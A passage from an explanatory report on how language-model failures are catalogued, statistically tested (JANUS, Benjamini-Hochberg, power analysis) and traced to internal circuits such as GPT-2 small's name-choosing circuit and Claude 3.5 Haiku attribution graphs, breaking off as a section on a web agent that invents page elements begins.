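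High coverage can also be misleading. One filter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B stops any TypeScript output that begins with blank space, which for that model nearly always leads to an empty program. The same filter caught every invalid output from Google's Gemma 3 12B, so its coverage was 100%. But Gemma often begins valid programs with a blank line too, so the filter stopped many of those as well and was useless for telling Gemma's errors from its successes.

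Patterns in MLIR were also mostly specific to one model. On average, a model's filters caught 69.4% of its own errors but only 24.4% of other models' errors. ErrorAtlas pools 83 models into one category list, which can't show such differences unless someone breaks the list down by model.

Because the filters can act on the model, they can also be used to test what happens when an error is blocked. With all its filters on, 70% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's TypeScript programs compiled, up from 16%. But blocking one error sometimes exposed another. The first round of filters cut one kind of syntax error from 260 in 500 outputs to 7, while references to undefined names rose from 23 to 51. The share of errors a filter catches can therefore differ from the share of failures it removes. A program can also compile without solving the problem, and most of the other models solved at most two more of the 50 problems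 with filters than without.

### Whether failures fall into a few modes

If most failures belong to a few recurring types, studying a modest number of them should reveal most of what is wrong with a model. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that this holds under certain conditions. They accept that no finite list of repairs can cover every use of language models, because new tasks and tools keep creating new ways to fail. But a company that uses a model for one purpose, with fixed tools, users and standards, should see the same failures again and again. They propose that the number of types discovered after *T* failures is at most

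*A* + σ ln *T*,

until the list is complete, where *A* and σ are constants for that use. With their suggested value of 1.85 for σ, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures. The common types would appear early, and the rest would be rare and expensive to find.

ErrorAtlas is their strongest evidence, and its 17 categories from 10,000 failures give the value of 1.85 if *A* is zero. But the number 17 depends partly on ErrorMap's instructions, which allow at most 25 categories and require names that refer to general skills, not subjects. Even with ten times as many failures, however varied, ErrorMap would return no more than 25 categories. Each category can also have up to 25 subcategories, and each of those up to 25 more, so the number of types depends on the level at which one counts. ErrorAtlas also pools dozens of models and datasets rather than covering one fixed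 use.

The ProbeLLM results fit the formula poorly. With σ at 1.85, doubling the number of failures should add only one or two types, but Llama, with about twice as many failures as DeepSeek, had nine more clusters. This isn't a fair test of the formula, because it compares different models and ProbeLLM is designed to look for new topics. Depending on the model, 32% to 51% of failures belonged to no cluster, which is a bigger problem for the formula. In the MathCAMPS data, five of 49 skills accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors, well above an even share, but the stronger GPT-4o had only one skill above the threshold, and 89% of its errors were in other skills.

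Kim and colleagues' filters are better evidence for the theory, because each task is fixed and each filter is an actual repair. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the *m* most common of *C* error types account for ln *m* / ln *C* of the errors, or 37% for three types out of 20. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MLIR, the top three filters accounted for 70% of what all 20 caught, so the errors were more concentrated than the formula predicts. For the same model on TypeScript, the top three accounted for only 23% of what all the filters caught.

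So the claim is true of some models on some tasks, and a developer would have to check it for each use. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has published the most direct check for any list of language model errors. An analyst would go through failures from one deployment in random order and count the distinct types found after 100, 200, 400 and so on. If the count levelled off, that would support their view, provided that the analyst had no limit on the number of types and defined each one precisely enough for others to count it the same way. The check also needs many failures, and good models may not produce enough. Gemma 3 12B wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, so Kim and colleagues had 25 invalid outputs from 500 to learn filters from, and those filters caught 4% of its errors.

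## A statistical check on proposed failure patterns

Language models and clustering algorithms can propose dozens of failure patterns for a single model. With that many candidates, some properties unrelated to the errors will show a large lift by chance and rank near the top, so lift alone can't reliably identify the real patterns.

### The strongest of 40 patterns

Suppose an analyst tests 40 properties, none of which affects a model's errors. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one property passes is

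1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

On average, two will pass. If the properties overlap, as "long question" and "many sentences" do, the false alarms tend to occur together, which lowers the 87% but leaves the average at two. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that even eight independent tests give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

Picking the largest lift also exaggerates its size. Suppose the model answers 80 questions and gets 40% wrong, and each property applies to half of the questions. The lift of an unrelated property then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 40 such properties, all independent, the largest lift will typically be about 26 points in either direction. The lifts of real patterns are exaggerated too, though less, because the patterns that rank highest are often those whose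 measured lift was increased by chance.

### How JANUS works

JANUS, which Repantis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, checks patterns that an auditor or another tool has proposed:

1. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties without looking at the errors in the audit. Each property needs enough examples both with and without it.
2. The auditor splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set, and measures each property's lift on the discovery set.
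3. JANUS creates *decoys* by shuffling the yes/no labels of real properties among the discovery examples. If a property applied to 30 examples, its decoy applies to a random 30, so any lift the decoy shows is luck.
4. JANUS uses the decoys to set a threshold, and keeps the properties whose lift reaches it in either direction.
5. The auditor measures the lift of those properties again on the holdout set. Repantis and colleagues call a pattern *confirmed* if the lift has the same sign as before and is still at least 10 points.

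To set the threshold, JANUS estimates the *false discovery proportion*, which is the share of selected properties that passed by luck. For a threshold τ, the estimate is

(*L*/*K*) × *D*(τ) / max(1, *R*(τ)),

where *L* is the number of real properties, *K* is the number of decoys, and *R*(τ) and *D*(τ) are how many of each reach the threshold. *D*(τ)/*K* is the share of decoys that pass. Multiplying it by *L* gives the number of real properties that should pass by luck, and dividing by *R*(τ) turns this into a share of those selected.

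JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 10%. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, for example, six properties can pass a threshold if at most 12 decoys also pass it, since (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10.

### 160 constructed questions

Repantis and colleagues ran three audits, all on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. For the first, they wrote 160 questions about tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. One asked for the renewal code of project HARBOR-118. The model had to look up the project's vendor (KAPPA-759), then the vendor's subsidiary (SUBD-130), then the subsidiary's code (QZ-4421), but it answered KAPPA-759.

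Half the questions needed a long chain of lookups like this one. In the other half, a single table listed each project's code. The researchers also varied whether the question named a staff badge instead of a project, whether the tables contained confusingly similar rows, whether the needed rows were near the ends of the tables, and whether the tables were flattened into running text. The list consisted of these five properties and five combinations of them.

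The model got 58 questions wrong, and JANUS confirmed six patterns.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and staff badge | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, staff badge and similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
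| Long chain and flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five patterns all reflect the difficulty of long chains, which account for 52 of the 58 errors. The rates in the table also imply that the model failed 57.5% of long-chain questions with flattened tables and 72.5% of those with ordinary tables. So "long chain and flattened tables" has a large positive lift even though the model failed long-chain questions less often when the tables were flattened. An analyst who treated the five confirmed patterns as separate weaknesses might try to fix the table format, which probably isn't the problem.

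The sixth pattern is a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. Repantis and colleagues treat it as specific to this experiment.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 different splits of the questions, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern every time, but the three-part combination only 132 times. The long-chain result therefore doesn't depend on how the questions were divided, but the researchers had deliberately built that difficulty into them. The audit shows that JANUS can recover a very large weakness that is already on the list, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

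### Two benchmarks and a search for the worst groups

The other two audits used public benchmarks. MuSiQue asks questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 66 of 150 wrong. LongBench v2 asks multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the model got 59 of 115 wrong. The properties came from information about each question, such as its length, its subject area or the number of reasoning steps it needs. Seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2 had enough examples to test, and none got past the discovery stage.

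Repantis and colleagues also ran a slice search on the same answers. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a method that finds the groups with the highest scores among all combinations of properties. A group's score is

α(*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − α)(*n*/*n*ₛ − 1),

where *e*ₛ and *e* are the error rates in the group and overall, *n*ₛ and *n* are the numbers of examples, and α sets the importance of errors relative to size. With α at 0.95, for example, a group with twice the overall error rate scores 0.80 if it contains a quarter of the examples, but 0 if it contains a twentieth.

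SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. The 93% group combines three properties: a shorter document, many words shared between document and question, and few names. The model's overall error rate was 51%, but the difference could be due to chance, because 40 yes/no properties can form 79,040 groups of three and SliceLine's score doesn't account for how many groups the search has compared.

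Sagadeeva and Boehm thought false discoveries were unlikely because SliceLine returns only a few groups, sets a minimum group size, and leaves people to inspect the results with the help of statistical tests. Their argument is more plausible for the large datasets they designed SliceLine for than for 115 questions. Chung and colleagues, by contrast, built a correction for repeated testing into their own slice search. Some of the groups SliceLine found here may still be real, since the lists JANUS tested on the benchmarks did not include these combinations.

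A separate analysis of the LongBench v2 answers shows how much a selected lift can shrink on new data. On the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least 10 points. The strongest candidate was text with many names, on which the model's error rate was 36 points lower. A lift that large would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time for a single property chosen in advance, but on the holdout set the difference was 5 points.

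### A standard correction does the same job

Statisticians had ways of handling many tests long before JANUS. These methods usually start from a *p-value*, the probability of a lift at least as large as the observed one if the property has nothing to do with the errors. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it also misses many real effects.

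Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the average share of false findings instead. Their procedure sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank *r* at which

*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *qr*/*L*.

It then accepts the first *r* findings. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the expected share of false findings is at most *q*.

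Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial of heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons. One comparison found a difference in death rates, with a p-value of 0.0095. This was above the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so the difference was not significant under that correction. It was significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure because its p-value was the fourth smallest, and the limit for that rank is four times as high.

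With *q* at 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg selected the same six patterns as JANUS in the constructed audit and none on the benchmarks. Lowering *q* to 5% left only two patterns in the audit, while testing each property separately at 5% selected four. Two of the six therefore had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06 on the discovery set, although both held up on the holdout set.

To test for false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times so that no property had any real connection to them. They then counted how often each method still reported at least one pattern.

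| Audit | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, confirmed | Benjamini-Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini-Hochberg, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed questions | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. There, a single property can pass only if its lift exceeds every decoy's. If all 141 lifts are due to chance, the largest will still belong to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141), close to the 23% that the researchers measured. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate to about 10%.

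The holdout check helped both methods considerably. But the decoys seem to add nothing beyond what ordinary p-values provide, and Repantis and colleagues claim no advantage for them. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, an auditor would do better to use Benjamini-Hochberg and keep the holdout check.

### What a null result rules out

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect. Repantis and colleagues measured it with simulated data, in which one property raised the error rate by a known amount from a baseline of 40%. The simulations used the same numbers of questions, properties and decoys as the real audits.

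| Audit size | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed questions (160) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue (150) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

The MuSiQue audit would therefore miss a 15-point difference about 90% of the time. If none of the seven properties mattered, it would confirm no differences about 97% of the time. Since confirming none is nearly as likely either way, that result is very weak evidence against a 15-point difference. It is reasonable evidence against a 40-point difference on one of the seven properties, but not against a weakness the audit didn't test for.

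A larger audit would help, but the holdout rule limits how much. If half the questions have the property, *p* is the error rate without it and δ is the true lift, the holdout set needs roughly

2*z*² [(*p* + δ)(1 − *p* − δ) + *p*(1 − *p*)] / (δ − 0.10)²

questions for a given chance of passing, with *z* = 0.84 for an 80% chance. When *p* is 40%, a true lift of 20 points needs about 70 questions, 15 points needs about 280, and 12 points needs about 1,700. This is only for the holdout set and ignores the chance of failing at the discovery stage. Below 10 points, more questions make confirmation less likely, because the measured lift gets closer to a true value that is too small to pass.

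The total number of examples can also make an audit seem more powerful than it is. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, used 790 clips to audit a system that flags harmful TikTok videos. The system wrongly flagged 16.7% of safe clips with no identifiable language and 8.7% of safe clips in English, but those rates represent only two errors in 12 clips and four in 46. The audit had about 11% power to detect a gap of that size, and 80% power would require a gap of 36 to 41 points. As Subasi and Chudziak point out, researchers usually present a null result like this as evidence that a classifier is fair.

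It is more informative to report how large the difference could still be. If a MuSiQue property applied to half of the 150 questions and had an observed lift of zero, the 95% interval would run from about −16 to +16 points. The intervals have to be wider if they must hold for many groups at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a way to calculate bounds that hold simultaneously for a collection of groups. An auditor can use these bounds to certify that a model performs adequately on certain groups, which a list of patterns that failed the check can't do.

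### From a confirmed pattern to its cause

A confirmed pattern helps predict which inputs a model will fail on, but the property it identifies may only correlate with the real cause. For example, a model might fail more often on long inputs because they tend to contain tables, and the tables cause the failures.

The constructed questions avoid much of this problem because the researchers chose the properties themselves. But lengthening the chain also replaced one table with three, which added codes that the model could confuse with the answer. The model could have replied "KAPPA-759" because it stopped after the first lookup or because it picked the wrong code from a crowded page. A tester could keep the three tables and add a fourth that lists each project's code. If the errors then disappeared, the extra tables alone couldn't have caused them.

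In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual edits on a large scale to test how seven language models judged job, loan and university applications. They compared each model's decisions on pairs of applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one test, which changed a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion.

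They tested between 30 and 190 possible influences per model. Even with a Bonferroni correction, they could detect differences of about 4 to 5 points with 80% power, partly because a typical test used 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. Pairing also helps because both versions of an application are otherwise equally strong, so differences between applicants don't obscure the effect.

Even these edits don't always isolate a cause. An automated check removed 42% of the proposed influences because the edits also changed something else or had other flaws. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had an acceptance rate 4 percentage points higher for job applicants whose résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to the ethnic or cultural background that Spanish implies, and not only to the applicants' knowledge of a second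 language.

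## A circuit that explains correct answers but few errors

The tests described so far involve changing a model's input or counting its errors. Researchers who have a model's weights can also change the activity inside it to look for *circuits*, small parts of a neural network that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A mechanism could support a general claim about failures, because a model that handles every input of some kind in the same way should also fail on those inputs in predictable ways. But researchers usually find circuits by studying a task that the model does well, and the best-known circuit explains few of the model's errors.

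### How GPT-2 small picks a name

GPT-2 small is a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how it does this.

The model has 144 *attention heads*, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head reads information from some positions in the text, which is called *attending* to them, and moves it to others. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of these heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

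| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to send much the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
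| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" to the output if the name movers stop working |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They replaced what one head sends to a later part of the network with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and measured how much the answer changed. This identified the name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and kept tracing backwards in the same way.

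They tested the finished circuit by *ablation*, which means overwriting the activity of all the other heads so that it can't contribute to the task. Overwriting it with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's usual output. *Mean ablation* instead uses the head's average output over sentences with the same wording but three different names. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name appears twice. The parts of the network other than attention heads ran as usual.

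A language model gives every possible next word a score. In the full model, the right name outscored the wrong one by 3.56 on average. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that difference, recovering 87% of it. Researchers call this kind of match *faithfulness*.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore checked whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when both lose the same heads. The two usually responded alike, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference.

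### Matching the wrong answers

Faithfulness on this task mostly reflects correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in 100,000 sentences, and it chose the wrong one in only 884. They therefore report two numbers for a circuit. *Agreement on correct answers* is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. *Agreement on errors* is the share of the model's errors where the circuit gives the same wrong answer. If *e* is the model's error rate, then

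overall agreement = (1 − *e*) × agreement on correct answers + *e* × agreement on errors.

The model's error rate, *e*, is 0.9%, so agreement on errors hardly affects overall agreement. A rule that always picked the right name would match the model on 99.1% of sentences without explaining any of its errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit matches the model on about 98.8%.

Zhang and colleagues compared this circuit with three that automated methods had found. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the output. EAP-IG uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. The table also shows results for *resample ablation*, which replaces activity with values from one other sentence instead of an average.

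| Circuit | Correct answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Correct answers, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Choosing randomly between the two names would reproduce about half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce fewer, so they usually give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. This is surprising for the circuits found by automated methods, because those methods aimed to match the model's whole output, whether it was right or wrong.

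### Rare errors and close calls

The circuit may explain few errors because the methods had too few to work with. The model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 sentences that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits. In a follow-up with ACDC, they gave the errors half the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At those rates, the new circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers in the 100,000 test sentences.

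The gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, got 38% of the science questions wrong in the set used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

Another possible reason is that in many errors the model only slightly prefers the wrong name, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 94.9% of these narrow correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. If the circuit were just an imprecise copy of the model, it would change narrow correct answers and narrow errors about equally often, so it must favour the right name.

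Narrow margins do explain some of the gaps on other tasks. On the same kind of science questions, a circuit for Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those the model chose by a narrow margin, which is less than the 54.9% of errors it matched.

The gap can also disappear without any matching. One small model, which completes Python function documentation by choosing the next argument name from 14 candidates, is wrong about 35% of the time. Under mean ablation, the circuit EAP-IG found gave the same answer as the model on 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. A smaller gap is not always an improvement. For a hand-built circuit on this task, switching to resample ablation cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

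### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the name circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each restoring one head at one position in the sentence, and chose 63. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 errors.

The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%), and the extended one reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a drop of 106 sentences. On a further 5,200 sentences it fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

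Adding other heads also helps, but much less. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Another comparison raised the score of the repeated name by enough to lose as many correct answers as the repair did, and it reproduced 20% of the errors. The model's errors therefore depend on particular parts of the network that the original circuit leaves out.

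Many of the errors also seem to arise in the same way. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model wrongly predicts Courtney as the recipient. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. They took the altered signal from the extended circuit's S-inhibition heads and fed it to the original circuit's name movers, which then produced the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

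Part of that signal comes from the object being given. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with information from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 120 cases. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. They don't know which property of the object matters. They tested the route only on errors that the extension had recovered, which are 53% of all the errors in the test.

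The larger circuit explains the errors much better than the original did, but its 26 heads and 63 additions no longer amount to the three-step procedure that made the original easy to understand.

### "The keys" and a misleading feature

Another study of GPT-2 small started from the failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model freely continue 300 sentences of the same kind, and it failed on 61. That failure rate isn't comparable with the 0.9% error rate above, because the study counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure, even if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

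When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 sentences (93.3%), compared with 19 of 255 (7.5%) for the other seven objects. That is a lift of 86 points and coverage of 69% (42 of the 61 failures). Across five different sets of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for a cause inside the network. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The feature most strongly linked to failure had the label "cryptographic keys". A neat explanation would be that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

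Removing the feature's contribution lowered the number of sentences the model got right from 3 to 2 out of 45. In the other four sets of sentences, a different feature had the strongest link to failure. The test removed only one feature at one layer, so a cause could still lie earlier in the network or in several features together. The proposed explanation for the pattern in the inputs has no support, though the pattern itself is solid.

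### One task, several mechanisms

Using the name circuit to explain GPT-2 small's answers means assuming that the model handles all sentences of this kind in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026), Rai, Geva and Yao tested this assumption on four tasks and three models. They wrote variants of each task, such as sentences with three people instead of two, found a circuit for each variant, and checked whether it also worked on the others. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant if it did worse there than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

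| Task | Pairs of variants | Work both ways | Work one way only | Work neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions on the name task. Some failures were large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

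The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a circuit found mostly from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms.

Standard methods would hide such differences because they average over all examples of a task. They estimate how much each connection matters on each of *n* examples, and keep the connections with the highest averages:

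average score of a connection = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (its score on example *i*).

Suppose the model relies on connection A for half of the examples and connection B for the other half, and each scores 0.8 where it is used and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.4, the same as a connection that scores 0.4 on every example. The method keeps A and B, and the circuit works on the whole task even though the model never uses both on the same example. A connection used on only 1% of examples averages 0.008 even if it scores 0.8 on them, so the method may drop it. This could be one reason circuits miss errors, although the reweighting experiment suggests it isn't the only one.

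Rai and colleagues showed the merging directly by combining two unrelated tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, where a fully ablated network scores zero. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. The method produced a single circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks, and this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a task has a single mechanism.

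They propose first grouping the examples by which connections matter on each, and then looking for circuits. This grouping completely separated the unrelated tasks. Of the seven pairs of variants that failed both ways, it gave circuits with clearly different coverage for four, while random grouping did so for two. It did not consistently beat random grouping on the other pairs, so researchers can't yet use it to determine how many mechanisms a task has.

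Differences in mechanism may also help predict errors. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compared how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers of one to eight digits. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five families with similar circuits. Accuracy fell gradually within a family and sharply between some families. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 points. The number of families depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same, and a looser threshold produced only one.

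### Attribution graphs

Researchers can trace how a model produced one output instead of averaging over a task. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). They trained a *replacement model* that imitates the original with 30 million features, then drew *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. In this report's terms, an attribution graph is a case explanation.

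One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". These counterfactual tests are good evidence that the model used the proposed step on this prompt.

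Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They also say that their published examples are success cases, which are a biased sample, and that even in these the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The quarter is a rough judgement by the people who built the tool. They didn't choose the prompts to represent what users ask, so the figure isn't the share of the model's behaviour that they understood. If the method works best on simple prompts, the graphs may also reveal little about how the model handles harder ones.

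Later work has removed some of the limits. The original graphs took the model's attention as given, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a way to explain it in terms of features. *ADAG* (2026) automates describing the graphs, which people had done by hand. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the graphs from single words to whole turns of a conversation. In its test, each of eight questions depended on one paragraph of a 12-paragraph instruction. For all eight, the graphs gave that paragraph more weight than they did for a neutral question. These changes still don't show how often a graph is right about a new prompt.

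Combining many graphs could in principle turn explanations of individual cases into a general claim. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines graphs for 20 responses by small models to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. The researchers describe the result as a record of which concepts recur, not as a causal mechanism. All 20 responses had high scores for inattention, so the same concepts might be just as common in attentive responses.

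### What one mechanism can prove

A single well-tested case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. The experiment with California shows that a language model can answer a question like the one about Dallas without relying only on memorised sentences, and this holds however many other prompts the method can't explain. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" for this reason.

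A circuit can also suggest where a model will fail. If GPT-2 small discards the name that appears twice, it should have trouble when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence saying that Mary had a good day before the sentence in which John gives the milk to someone. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, it did so in only 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

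A circuit found by studying a task the model does well correctly predicted that the model would make many errors on sentences that repeat both names, but it reproduces few of the model's errors on ordinary sentences. These results are compatible because repeating both names disrupts the procedure the circuit describes, whereas many ordinary errors depend on parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when a sentence repeats both names.

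### From one prompt to many models

The evidence needed for a claim about a mechanism depends on what the claim covers. For a claim about one prompt, it may be enough to change the proposed step and see whether the answer changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that such a result doesn't extend to other inputs without further assumptions. Ablating the circuit over a set of prompts supports a claim about its average effect on those prompts, but doesn't show that it is the only mechanism or that it will matter on new kinds of prompt.

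To support a claim about a whole task, researchers therefore need to test it on variants of the task and on the model's errors. If they also want to claim what a head does throughout the model, they need to study that head on other tasks. For example, induction heads were known for continuing repeated sequences, but in the name circuit they mainly signal where a name appeared before.

Claims about many models need evidence from other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers must also say in what respect two models share a mechanism. Components could do the same job, sit in similar places, form at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or have a similar geometry in the weights. The two-step route from Dallas to Austin seems to be shared in the first sense, since *ADAG*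 cites very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B. It is less clear whether models share the name circuit. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

Retraining can move a component even when the design and data stay the same. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous word in four small models, each trained nine times. The heads appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly 2 billion words or pieces of words, but not always in the same layer. They formed early in training across these models, but even in the smallest model, only some copies had them in layer 3. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so whether they do the same job in each copy is still unknown.

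## A web agent that invents page elements

GPT-2 small had to choose between two names in a short sentence, whereas a web agent works from a prompt that contains a task, a summary of a web page, a list of possible actions and its own recent steps, and each choice affects which page it sees next. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026) tried to explain one recurring failure of such an agent by examining the model's internals. They could predict the failure fairly well and correct most cases, but they couldn't find out why it happens.

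### Buttons that aren't on the list

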